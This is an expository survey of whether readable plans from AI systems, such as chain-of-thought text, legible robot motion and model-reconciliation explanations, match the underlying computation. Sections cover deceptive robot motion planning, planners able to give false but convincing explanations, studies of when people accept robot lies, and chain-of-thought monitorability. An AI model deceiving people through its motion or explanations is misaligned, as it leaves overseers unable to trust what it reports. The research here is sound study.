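# Readable plans from opaque AI systems, and whether they match what the system does

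## What a readable plan is and how it can be checked

A readable plan is an account, in a form a person can follow, of what an AI system is going to do or why. It may be a list of steps, a written reason, a diagram, a short program, or a movement that makes the system's goal obvious. Many of the systems that now produce such plans choose their actions by a computation that nobody can follow, so anyone who relies on the plan needs to know whether it matches that computation.

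AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, has a readable part and an unreadable one. The readable part is a search. It tries a move, then a reply, then a reply to that, and anybody who knows the rules can read the result as a sequence of board positions. But the search cannot play every line out to the end of the game, so AlphaGo relies largely on a neural network to evaluate unfinished positions. The network takes in a position and outputs a number, roughly the chance of winning from there. That number depends on millions of numerical weights, set by training on a huge number of positions, and the weights contain no line of argument that a person could read. Engineers could easily make the program display three or four continuations that agree with the number, but a spectator might find them convincing and still not know why the network rated the position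 as it did.

An *opaque algorithm* is a procedure whose steps people cannot follow even when they can inspect all of it. Secrecy is usually not the problem. Peters (2022) distinguishes two obstacles in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. A program may be too long for anyone to check line by line in a lifetime. In a large neural network, the steps also interact in such complex ways that nobody can trace an output back to particular causes, although each operation is ordinary mathematics.

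The *mechanism* is the computation that produces the action or answer. In AlphaGo, it is the search and the networks together. In language models, the programs behind chatbots, the readable plan is usually the *chain of thought*, the text a model writes before its answer or action. Experiments are needed to determine whether that text is part of the mechanism.

### Faithful and plausible

A plan or explanation is *faithful* if it correctly reflects how the system works, and *plausible* if it convinces a reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged language processing researchers to stop conflating the two. They describe a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's real reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the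 worst kind.

Jacovi and Goldberg rule out testing faithfulness by asking people to judge explanations, because anyone who could judge whether an explanation matches the mechanism would already understand the mechanism and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help people do their jobs does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights words in a text as the grounds for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would do better with the highlights than without them, because silly-looking highlights go with wrong answers, even though the highlighted text had nothing to do with how the program reached its answer.

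People also give plausible but unfaithful explanations of their own choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gives the classic evidence. In what looked like a consumer survey, the two psychologists asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it.

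Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a choice by working out a plausible cause rather than by remembering the actual one. Another of their studies supports this. Readers of an extract from a novel said that certain descriptive passages had added to its emotional force, but leaving the passages out made no detectable difference. Other readers, who saw the passages only after reading a version without them, predicted almost the same effect. On this account, a report can still be right if the real cause happens to be an obvious one.

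Nisbett and Wilson concede several limits to their evidence. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position so as not to look foolish, and none of the studies shows that people could never report causes accurately. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's paper mixed, because researchers cited it constantly but no experimental programme had carried it on. Peters describes a follow-up by Johansson's group in which participants picked the more attractive of two faces and the experimenter swapped the pictures by sleight of hand. Most participants then sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

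Peters disagrees with philosophers who conclude that people are as opaque as machines. People who give a reason often hold themselves to it afterwards, which makes the report truer, while a program that explains another program's output does not do this. That seems right for separate explanation programs, which are the ones Peters discusses, but it is less clear for a language model that takes its own written plan as input to its next step.

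Complete faithfulness is too much to ask of an explanation, because an explanation simpler than the mechanism loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. Peters quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who says that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. Jacovi and Goldberg want a graded measure of faithfulness, so that users can judge for which tasks and kinds of input an explanation is faithful enough to be useful.

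### How a plan can relate to the mechanism

Four relations between plan and mechanism cover most systems, and it is often hard to tell from the plan alone which of them holds.

In the simplest case, the plan drives the action. A program writes a list of steps, stores it and executes it, so deleting a step prevents that step from happening. The process that wrote the list may be opaque, so the plan can accurately describe what the program will do without explaining why. A model's chain of thought sometimes drives its action in the same way. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), earlier work has shown that on sufficiently difficult tasks the written text becomes a necessary part of the computation. The same model might not need the text on an easier task, so whether the text drives the action can change from one question to the next.

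Even when a person has a plan, it may be too strong to say that the plan drives what they do. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, made this case in *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), a report that became a well-known book in 1987. It starts with two navigators. The European charts a course and relates every move to it. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, has only a destination and steers by the wind, the waves and the stars. He can point to where he is going at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman argues that both men are doing the same sort of thing when they steer, continually responding to circumstances, and that the European's plan, which seems to explain his steering, neither determines it nor adequately reconstructs it. In her account, people use plans as a resource while they act.

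In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will see it. A plan can therefore omit details and still be faithful, and it can influence an action without controlling it.

A system can also use its behaviour to show an observer what it intends to do. For example, a cyclist may move to the middle of the lane well before a turn to let the driver behind know it is coming. Designers can build this into a machine by scoring each possible movement partly on what an onlooker will infer from it. The movement is then both the readable plan and the action, so the two cannot disagree. However, the onlooker can still draw the wrong inference, and even one who guesses the goal correctly learns little about the computation behind the movement.

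Engineers can instead make the readable part afterwards, by fitting a simple model, a *surrogate*, to the opaque one. Peters describes a prominent method of this kind called LIME. It takes a single decision, varies features of the input, records how the output changes, and fits a linear model to the results, which gives a short list of weighted features. For a medical diagnosis the list might read "sneeze, headache, no fatigue, so flu". The opaque system did not build this list when it made its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg give the usual measure of how well a surrogate imitates the original, *fidelity*, which is the surrogate's accuracy in reproducing the original's decisions. A high score on the tested inputs doesn't show that the two models agree on other inputs. If engineers run the surrogate in place of the original, the readable model makes the decisions and there is no longer a mismatch,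 but they lose whatever the original did better.

A plan is least reassuring when the system writes it alongside a computation that does not use it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a classifier with an extra component trained on human-written explanations. The training pushes the component to produce the sort of text people write, but nothing guarantees that this text reflects how the classifier works. A chain of thought can have the same problem if the model would have given the same answer without it.

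### Four checks

Suppose a hospital delivery cart can take corridor A or corridor B, and before each trip its screen shows a line such as "Corridor A, because it is shorter". On a hundred trips, the cart always takes the corridor on the screen, and that corridor is always the shorter one. But the network that steers the cart has learned to head for the brighter corridor, which in this building is also always the shorter. A separate program takes the network's choice and adds the reason people usually give for a route. The screen therefore gives the wrong reason for the correct route, and more trips under the same conditions would not reveal the error.

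**Comparing the plan with the action** measures *coherence*, the agreement between the action a system states and the action it takes. This takes little effort and needs no access to the system's internals. If the screen shows A and the cart takes B, either the plan was wrong or something overrode it. A match is much weaker evidence, because different computations can produce the same behaviour. A second cart that really did choose by length would make every trip exactly as this one does. Some tests of explanations assume otherwise. One assumption Jacovi and Goldberg find in the literature is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Suchman had already noticed that if identical behaviour is the criterion for identical processes, asking about the process adds nothing to asking about the behaviour, and if it is not, no test of behaviour can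 show whether the processes are the same.

The other three checks are *intervention tests*, at least when researchers complete them. Researchers change one thing and observe whether the action changes as it should.

**Editing the plan** shows whether the action depends on it. Someone could overwrite the line on the screen with "Corridor B" before the cart moves. The cart would still go down A, so the text does not determine the route. With a language model, researchers can alter a step in the chain of thought and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the altered step or corrected it later. If the answer changes, it should match what the edited plan implies, since a garbled plan can disrupt the system in unpredictable ways. Even a clear result covers only the step from plan to action, and the stated reasons for the plan could still be false.

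**Changing the supposed cause in the input** can reveal those reasons. If a detour makes corridor A the longer way and the lights stay the same, the cart still takes A. If the detour is removed and the lights in A are dimmed, the cart takes B, and the screen wrongly labels B the shorter route. Together, these two trials show that the cart is responding to the lighting rather than the distance, which a hundred ordinary trials could not show. Nisbett and Wilson used the same logic on people when they cut passages from the novel and compared the effect with what readers reported.

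For programs that classify text, the common version is *erasure*. Researchers delete the words that an explanation marks as important and expect the decision to change, or delete the unimportant ones and expect it to stay the same. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this assumes different parts of the input contribute independently, which they do not endorse. If either of two words is enough to produce the decision, deleting one changes nothing, even though both matter. A more basic limit is that experimenters can only vary causes they have thought of, so a team that suspected only distance and traffic would never have changed the lights.

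**Reading or altering the internal activity** is the most direct check and the hardest to interpret. When a network processes an input, its internal activity is a long list of numbers. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to read a given piece of information from that list, such as whether corridor A is the shorter. If the probe succeeds on fresh examples, the information is there in some form, but the network may not use it. The cart's network could easily encode the whole floor plan, including the lengths of the corridors, and still steer by light. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) quotes a further warning that a more complex probe may infer features the network does not use at all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes how probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and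 found many kinds of information in networks. It cautions that researchers still need to consider what they can conclude from the presence of information.

Researchers therefore try altering the network's internal activity. In one popular method, they average the activity over inputs that go with one behaviour, average it over inputs that go with another, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, *v*. While the network runs, they add a multiple of *v* to the activity *h*, which gives *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the push. Suppose that pushing along the direction for "A is brighter" turns the cart towards A, but pushing along the direction for "A is shorter" does nothing. That would be good evidence about what the steering depends on.

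Barez and colleagues accept such results as evidence of causal influence, but not as an explanation of the mechanism. The intervention may change several features at once or produce the behaviour through an unintended pathway, and a direction that works on one task or model may fail on another. A null result is also inconclusive, because a network can hold the same information in several places.

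In response, some researchers have asked for a weaker standard than faithfulness. To catch a model that is about to misbehave, a supervisor needs warning signs to appear somewhere in its chain of thought, but doesn't need every sentence to be accurate. *Monitorability* is how well an observer who reads the chain of thought and the actions can detect a given property of the behaviour. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* treats it as a concrete alternative to faithfulness, but calls measuring it efficiently an open problem. The hospital cart would also do badly by this standard, at least for an observer concerned about the lights, because its screen never mentions them.

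## A robot arm that moves so that people can guess its goal

A robot arm usually has no screen to show its plan, so a person working beside it has to guess its goal from its movement. Suppose two bottles stand close together on a table and the arm reaches for the one on the right. The most direct path goes almost straight ahead, and for much of the way the arm could be heading for either bottle. If it swings out to the right first, the person can tell sooner which bottle it is reaching for, but the path is longer and looks a little odd.

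Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties of movement. *Predictable* motion is what an observer who already knows the goal expects to see. *Legible* motion lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. The two can conflict because they depend on opposite inferences, one from the goal to the movement and the other from the movement to the goal. Roboticists had tended to assume that a robot moving as people expect would also make its intentions clear. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the difference to handwriting. People write neatly in a note for somebody else and scrawl in their own diary, and a friend who opened the diary would expect the scrawl even though it is hard to read.

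Researchers who study planning for whole tasks rather than arm movements use the words a little differently. In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) call behaviour that matches the observer's expectations *explicable*, and use "predictable" only for a plan whose remaining steps the observer can foresee.

### The observer model

To move legibly, the robot needs a model of the person watching. Dragan and Srinivasa base theirs on a finding from psychology, that people expect others to pursue their goals efficiently. The model gives each path a cost *C*, which is low if the path is efficient, so the most predictable path to a goal is the cheapest one. An observer who has seen only the beginning of a movement then favours the goals for which it would have been a sensible beginning:

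P(*G* | path so far) ∝ P(*G*) · exp(−[*C*(path so far) + *V*<sub>G</sub>(*Q*) − *V*<sub>G</sub>(*S*)])

*S* is the start, *Q* is the hand's current position, and *V*<sub>G</sub> is the cost of the lowest-cost path from a given point to goal *G*. P(*G*) is how likely the observer thought *G* was before anything moved. The square brackets contain the extra cost, which is how much more the best trip to *G* now costs than it would have cost from the start. The symbol ∝ means the results still need scaling to add up to 1 over all the goals. A fuller version would sum over every path the robot might still take, which is hard to compute, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate the sum using only the lowest-cost path.

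In a small example, the hand starts at (0, 0), the right goal is at (1, 2) and the left goal is at (−1, 2), so each goal is 2.24 from the start. The observer thinks both goals are equally likely. The cost function is path length, which keeps the arithmetic easy. Dragan and Srinivasa instead use the squared velocity added up over the movement, which also favours straight lines.

At (0.5, 1), the hand is halfway along the straight path to the right goal. A trip to that goal would include no extra distance, so its weight is exp(0) = 1. The left goal is now 1.80 away. Going there would bring the whole trip to 2.92, which is 0.68 longer than necessary, so the left goal's weight is about 0.504. The right goal therefore has probability 1/1.504, or 0.665.

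If the hand instead goes in a straight line to (1, 1), it has travelled 1.41 and has 1 left to go. The extra distance is 0.18 for the right goal and 1.41 for the left, which gives weights of 0.837 and 0.243 and a probability of 0.775 for the right goal. The whole path is about 8% longer than the direct one.

The *legibility score* averages this probability over the whole movement, giving more weight to the early part:

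legibility = ∫ P(*G*\* | path up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

*G*\* is the true goal. One possible weighting is *f*(*t*) = *T* − *t*, where *T* is the duration, so a moment a quarter of the way through counts three times as much as one three-quarters through. The planner starts from the predictable path and repeatedly bends it in whatever direction raises the score. Exaggeration is an old principle of film animation. The planner wasn't programmed to use it, but the optimisation produced exaggerated reaches.

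The path needs to bend more when the goals are close together. But if there are three goals in a row and the robot is reaching for the middle one, the straight path is the most legible, because any swerve would suggest one of the other two. The planner may also move the hand closer to an obstacle than an onlooker would expect, if that helps onlookers tell the goals apart.

The model has a flaw in that it never penalises a detour merely for being long. The cost already spent is the same whichever goal the robot has, so it drops out when the probabilities are scaled. With two goals and the squared-velocity cost, the optimiser can keep pushing the path outwards forever. A real person would eventually decide that the robot was broken, or that it wanted neither bottle. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore add the condition *C*(path) ≤ β, which limits how costly, and so how unexpected, the motion may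 become. They call the permitted region a *trust region*, because the observer model is credible only inside it.

### Tests on video

For their first experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them slowed-down videos of a character reaching for one of two nearby objects. The character was a dot, a two-armed robot named HERB, or a human whose head the researchers had cropped out so that viewers couldn't guess the goal from the person's gaze. Each character took two paths, one that the model scored as more predictable and one that it scored as more legible.

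Some participants knew the goal, drew the path they expected and then rated on a seven-point scale how well the video matched it. They rated the predictable paths 0.8 points higher on average, a statistically significant but small effect. The effect was clear for the dot. Dragan and Srinivasa also count the result for the human as a success, but the p-value they print, 0.28, does not support that unless it is a misprint. For HERB, contrary to the prediction, the legible path matched people's expectations at least as well as the predictable one.

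The researchers then asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, and got five different answers. One thought the hand was too big and would knock over the other object. Another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. This is a serious problem for the model, because every probability in it depends on the cost function the observer has in mind, which apparently varies from person to person.

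The other participants did not know the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it. A wrong guess scored 0, and a right guess scored more the earlier it came. Legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable paths 5.73, while random guessing would average 2.5. The difference between legible and predictable paths was also significant but small.

A second experiment varied the limit β, using only the dot. It compared seven paths, from the predictable one to a very exaggerated one at β = 320, and collected 297 usable responses. Every path with a limit of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the predictable path, and this time the effect was fairly large. The average score peaked at β = 40. Dragan and Srinivasa had expected it to fall at higher limits, but it did not fall significantly.

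This seems to be because people watching the most extreme path either guessed almost at once or waited until the end, so the score didn't reflect any confusion in between. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path and then guessed the goal. They were more often right, and more confident, at β = 40 than at either extreme. Those who saw the β = 320 path were also much more inclined to believe that the dot was going for neither goal. This follow-up is the main evidence for a trust region.

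### Working beside the robot

Guessing a robot's goal is easier while watching a video than while also doing a job. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a real robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the person collected the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins, so anyone who recognised the cup early could start early. Each person prepared four orders with each of three kinds of motion. The third order was the main test, because its cups stood close together and far from the robot.

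Besides predictable and legible motion, the robot used *functional* motion, which only has to reach the goal without hitting anything. A common planning method produced it by sampling arm positions at random and linking them until they formed a clear path. The researchers generated several such paths and deliberately picked the least legible, so the comparison with functional motion is lopsided. The comparison between predictable and legible motion is fairer.

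On the test order, people identified the cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. The time for the whole order did not fall significantly (p = 0.27). In the videos, some people who had guessed early hesitated and looked back at the robot to make sure. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible version overall.

People also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable, though by the definitions it was not. Some described it as "direct" or "efficient", and a few wrongly said the predictable arm had started towards the wrong cup. The researchers suspected that people were rationalising, and that whichever motion was easiest to work with came to seem natural. To check, they showed videos to 16 people who had no cup to guess, and these people chose the predictable motion about 70% of the time. Like the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's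 stocking study, the tea-makers gave confident descriptions that did not match what had happened.

### Motion that misleads

A robot that can calculate what an observer will infer can also try to mislead the observer. *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2014) applies the model to deception, with games and sports among the intended uses. The formula for the observer is unchanged, but the planner looks for the path that makes the probability of the true goal as low as possible.

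In the example above, a hand heading for the goal on the right could mislead an observer by first going to (−1, 1). At that point, the observer model gives the goal on the right a probability of only 0.225, but the full path is 63% longer than the direct one. Going straight up the middle would be a shorter detour, and would keep the probability at exactly 0.5 until the hand turned.

Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, a longer version of the work, began by asking six people and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths for a simple robot. In 67% of cases the six exaggerated the movement towards the wrong goal. Another 14% of the paths switched back and forth between the goals, and about 5% stayed ambiguous as long as possible. The model can produce all three types of path by optimising for different things. It maximises the probability of a decoy goal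 to exaggerate, alternates the goal it conveys to switch, and minimises the gap between the two goals' probabilities to stay ambiguous. Exaggeration keeps the probability of the true goal lowest along the way, which may be why people chose it so often.

In tests, the paths deceived new observers, and the model's path did about as well as the animator's. The strategy that worked best in a single encounter stopped working when the robot had to deceive the same person repeatedly. Some people who were fooled did not believe that a robot could have deceived them on purpose.

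This makes legible motion less reassuring than it first appears. When the hand is at (1, 1), the observer cannot tell until it turns whether the robot's motion is revealing that its goal is the right-hand bottle or disguising that its goal is the left-hand one.

### Plans made of separate actions

An arm's path is continuous, but many robots plan in separate steps, such as picking up a parcel, driving to the depot and unloading it. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström apply the idea to such plans using existing planning programs. These programs take a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions with their requirements and effects, then search for an efficient sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

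The planner first produces up to 200 different plans for the true goal. After each step of each plan, the method estimates what an observer would think the goal is. For every candidate goal, it divides the number of steps in the shortest plan by the number in the shortest plan that includes the actions seen so far. If the shortest plan takes 10 steps, and the shortest one containing those actions takes 12, the ratio is 0.83. A ratio of 1 means that the actions add no extra steps if this is the goal. The method converts the ratios into probabilities, and a plan scores well if the true goal has a high probability throughout. The method then subtracts a penalty for length and picks the plan with the best result.

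Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that earlier methods for legible motion assumed an observer who could see everything the robot did. Persiani and Hellström let the robot judge its plan from the observer's point of view, even if the observer misses some actions or has a poorer map.

They ran the method on nine standard planning problems, each with four candidate goals. The gain in legibility and the extra length varied widely between problems. When the observer saw everything and there was no penalty for length, plans for moving around a campus scored 32% higher than the shortest plans and were 10% longer. In a block-stacking problem, the score rose to 2.4 times that of the shortest plan, but the plans were more than six times as long, because some loops of actions keep raising the score without making progress toward the goal. In another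 problem there was no gain. In a parcel-delivery problem, a small penalty for length cut the plans from 3.2 times the minimum length to 1.17 times, but it also removed most of the gain in legibility.

The same runaway exaggeration made the trust region necessary for the arm. Persiani and Hellström measured legibility only with their own observer model and left tests on people to future work. Given what happened with HERB, it would be unwise to assume that people will interpret these plans as the model predicts.

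### What the onlooker does not learn

A legible reach can show which bottle the robot is about to take, but not why, because the planner is given the goal and computes only how to convey it.

The motion also doesn't show how the controller works. In the tea study, participants rated whether the robot could reason about how to make its goal easier to predict. The average ratings were almost the same for predictable motion (5.11) and legible motion (5.27), although only the legible planner contained a model of the observer. People read even more into the functional motion, whose twists came from random sampling. One thought the robot was "searching before selecting a cup", and another said it had "tricked me".

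Finding out whether a model of the observer had shaped the reach would require an intervention test, such as removing the left-hand bottle. A legible planner should then reach straight for the right-hand bottle, because there is no rival goal to rule out. A straight reach would be decent evidence that the left-hand bottle had caused the swerve, but a planner that merely kept its distance from other bottles might also reach straight.

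## A planner that explains its plan to someone with a different picture of the task

Someone who knows a robot's goal can still find its behaviour puzzling if they misunderstand how the robot works. The Fetch, a wheeled robot with a single arm, has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Somebody who doesn't know this and sees it pick up a block, then fold itself up before setting off, will probably think it is wasting time. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) use the Fetch to introduce a method for explaining plans to people whose picture of the task differs from the robot's. They argue that earlier planners mostly justified their plans in terms of their own picture of the task, which helps an engineer who shares it but few other people.

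### Two models of the same task

The planner works from a *planning model*, a formal description of the starting situation, the goal and the available actions. Each action has a cost, *preconditions* that must hold before the robot can perform it, and *effects*, which are the facts it makes true or false. An *optimal* plan has the lowest total cost.

The robot plans with its own model of the task. It also has an estimate of the model the person thinks the robot uses, called the person's model here. In the Fetch example, the two models differ in three facts.

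| | Robot's model | Person's model |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions for driving | robot at the starting point, arm tucked, torso lowered | robot at the starting point |
| Effects of tucking | arm tucked, torso lowered | arm tucked |
| Effects of crouching | torso lowered | torso lowered |

The robot has to carry a block from one place to another. If every action costs 1, its optimal plan is to pick up the block, tuck, drive and put the block down, which costs 4. In the person's model, the robot could skip the tuck and finish at a cost of 3. Let *M*<sub>R</sub> be the robot's model and *M*<sub>H</sub> the person's. Let *C*(π, *M*) be the cost of plan π in model *M*, and *C*\*(*M*) the lowest cost of any plan in that model. The robot's plan is optimal in its own model, so *C*(π, *M*<sub>R</sub>) = *C*\*(*M*<sub>R</sub>), but not in the person's, so *C*(π, *M*<sub>H</sub>) > *C*\*(*M*<sub>H</sub>).

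### Doing what the person expects

The robot can deal with the mismatch by changing its plan. In *explicable planning*, it looks for a plan that works in its own model and has close to the minimum cost in the person's model, so that *C*(π, *M*<sub>H</sub>) ≈ *C*\*(*M*<sub>H</sub>). This plan may be worse than the best one in the robot's own model. Sometimes no such plan exists. In the Fetch example, the plan the person expects would tip the robot over, and every plan that works includes a step the person would think unnecessary.

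Researchers had used "explicable", "predictable" and "legible" in overlapping and sometimes conflicting ways, so Chakraborti and colleagues wrote the survey *Explicability?* to distinguish the terms. Their example is a robot that crosses a grid and cannot go backwards. If the robot's arm sticks out and might hit a wall, the robot may take a longer route. An observer who expects the shortest path will find this route inexplicable, but can predict the rest of it if there is only one way to continue after the first step. When several equally short paths lead to the goal, each is explicable, but the observer can't tell which one the robot will take. Legibility concerns only whether the observer can tell which goal the robot has.

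The survey also points out that a plan can be explicable even when the observer is wrong about the goal, because the robot may achieve the expected goal while pursuing a different one. An observer's lack of surprise is therefore weak evidence that they understand the robot's behaviour.

### Correcting the person's model

*Model reconciliation* keeps the robot's optimal plan and changes the person's model. The robot communicates a set of facts *E*, which updates the person's model to *M̂*. The explanation is *complete* if no other plan has a lower cost in *M̂*, so that *C*(π, *M̂*) = *C*\*(*M̂*). Showing only that the plan works would not be enough, because the person might still see a better one.

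A *minimally complete* explanation contains the fewest facts that make the robot's plan optimal in the person's model. Listing every difference between the two models would always be complete, but it could take a long time and make the relevant facts hard to find. To find a minimally complete explanation, the planner starts with the person's model and changes one fact at a time to match the robot's. After each change, it checks whether the robot's plan is now optimal. It tries single changes before pairs, and pairs before larger sets.

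The Fetch search has three possible first changes:

- If the person learns only that tucking also lowers the torso, they still think the robot can drive with its arm out, so the plan looks one step too long.
- If they learn only that driving requires a lowered torso, the plan looks impossible, because they believe tucking leaves the torso up. They would expect the robot to crouch instead.
- If they learn only that driving requires a tucked arm, the robot's plan becomes the cheapest in their model. The search stops, and this one fact is the explanation.

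This explanation can stop working if the person learns more. Suppose they later discover that driving also requires a lowered torso. They still don't know that tucking lowers it, so they would expect the robot to tuck and then crouch, and the plan would no longer make sense to them. A *monotonic* explanation stays complete whichever of the remaining differences the person learns about. For the Fetch, the shortest one has two facts: driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking lowers the torso. The planner finds it by working backwards from the robot's model, searching for the largest set of facts it can safely leave out.

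There can be more than one shortest explanation. The Fetch could equally well say that driving requires a tucked arm and that tucking lowers the torso. The method does not rank these explanations, but people may prefer one. According to the 2020 survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making*, users value some corrections more than others even when the theory treats them as equivalent.

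To test how much the method shortens explanations, Chakraborti and colleagues took standard planning problems and made artificial "human" models by randomly deleting preconditions and effects. In four block-stacking problems, each with ten differences between the planner's model and the "human" one, the minimally complete explanations had two or three facts and the monotonic ones had three to five. In four parcel-delivery problems with five differences each, even the minimally complete explanations had four or five facts, so they left out little.

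The search is slow because it has to solve a new planning problem for every model it considers. In a separate test on block-stacking problems, it took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, but between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten. A faster version replaces the check for optimality with simpler tests. On two of the delivery problems, it returned three facts where the shortest complete explanation has five, so those explanations must have been incomplete.

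### Talking less or driving further

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combine the two approaches. Their planner chooses a plan and an explanation together so as to minimise

|*E*| + α · [*C*(π, *M*<sub>R</sub>) − *C*\*(*M*<sub>R</sub>)]

Here |*E*| is the number of facts the robot communicates, and the term in square brackets is the plan's extra cost to the robot. The plan must work in the robot's model and be optimal in the person's updated model. With a small α, the robot accepts a higher-cost plan to avoid a long explanation, while with a large α it keeps its best plan and explains more.

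A Fetch robot demonstrated this in a mock search-and-rescue mission. A commander outside the building has an old map, but rubble has blocked the route the commander expects, and collapsed walls have opened another. With a low α, the robot clears some rubble to stay closer to the expected route and has to report only that one passage is blocked. With a high α, it goes through the new opening and reports the blocked passage and two newly open ones. Even the most explicable plan needed some explanation, because the expected route no longer existed.

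On a set of similar maps, plans with lower costs needed longer explanations. The robot's optimal plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed explanations of 2.5 facts on average. Intermediate plans averaged a cost of 8.5 and needed one fact, while fully explicable plans averaged 16 and needed none. If these averages described a single problem, the planner would choose the explicable plan when α was below about 0.13, the intermediate plan between 0.13 and 0.5, and the robot's optimal plan above that. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that the formula leaves out the person's effort in following a plan or an explanation.

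### What people made of the explanations

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with the same main title as the original paper, reports two studies using maps of a damaged building. In the first, 22 people took the part of the robot. Each explained 12 plans to a teammate with an outdated map by marking corrections on it. Twelve of them could mark as much as they liked and mostly gave every difference between the maps. The other ten were told to use as little information as possible and mostly produced minimally complete explanations. In both groups, people were more confident that corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many of those with no limit also added notes in their own words.

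The second study gave 27 people the commander's role. They looked at the robot's plan on each of 12 maps and judged whether it was optimal or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for a wrong one. They lost 5 points for asking for an explanation and none for passing, and people with higher scores were paid more. People who asked for an explanation mostly judged correctly. They asked less often when the plan was optimal on their own map, but still did so about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and to people being imperfect planners.

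The studies are decent evidence that people can use corrections to a map. Corrections to preconditions and effects, as in the Fetch example, may be harder to understand, but neither study tested them. The second study included no unworkable plans or false explanations, so it can't show whether a convincing explanation would lead people to accept a bad plan.

### False explanations

An explanation can be complete without being true. The original method ensures that explanations are true, relative to the robot's model, with a separate rule that allows only changes consistent with that model. Without this rule, the Fetch could falsely tell the person that it can put a block down only with its arm tucked. The best plan in the person's model would then include a tuck, and the robot's plan would be optimal in that model. The false explanation contains one fact, like the true one, and passes the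 same test for completeness. Chakraborti and colleagues noted in 2017 that relaxing the rule would let a planner deceive people in this way.

A lie can even be shorter than a true explanation. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) describes a rescuer who takes a roundabout route because of several heaps of rubble. To justify the route truthfully, the rescuer would have to mention all of them, but could instead justify it by falsely reporting that one particular door is blocked.

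The researchers asked 147 people online what they thought of this and other ways of misleading a teammate. One group considered two human rescuers, another a robot misleading a human, and the third a human misleading a robot. About 60% of the third group approved of the lie about the door. When the question added that the teammate would probably find out, approval held up only in the third group. Across the scenarios, people tended to be clearly for or against misleading the teammate, with no consensus.

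Another question is closer to faithfulness. The rescuer explains the route by saying, accurately, that the left and right blocks of the building have no connection in the upper part of the map, but did not reason in those terms when planning. In the group considering two humans, more than half approved of the explanation and 15% objected. Support was stronger in both groups considering a robot. People apparently cared more about whether the explanation was true of the building than about whether it matched the reasoning behind the route.

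Chakraborti and Kambhampati give no firm rule for when a robot may lie. They suggest that lying might be acceptable when the machine can sense or compute far more than the person, as some people have argued for doctors. Whether it is would depend on how competent the machine is, how sure it can be of the consequences, and how much is at stake. But they caution that support for deception in medicine has fallen over time, and that patients lose trust once the practice becomes known. They also note that a doctor and patient both expect the patient to recover and regain their independence, and that people and machines usually have no such shared expectation.

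The comparison with medicine seems weak for a rescue team, because the commander also uses the map for other decisions. A commander who wrongly believes that a door is blocked may send the next rescuer by a longer route.

*Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the everyday example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to make them eat healthily. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) write in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book on this line of research, that it is not clear whether people want AI systems to tell white lies.

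### What a true explanation leaves out

A true explanation gives a reason why the plan is good in the robot's model, but doesn't describe how the planner found it. Chakraborti and colleagues present this as a strength, because an account of how a program reached its decision depends on the algorithm and mainly helps experts debug it, while an account of why needs to refer only to the knowledge behind the decision. Two planners with the same model and different search methods could therefore share an explanation. Such an explanation is arguably enough for many purposes, since a second program can check the plan against the model without repeating the search.

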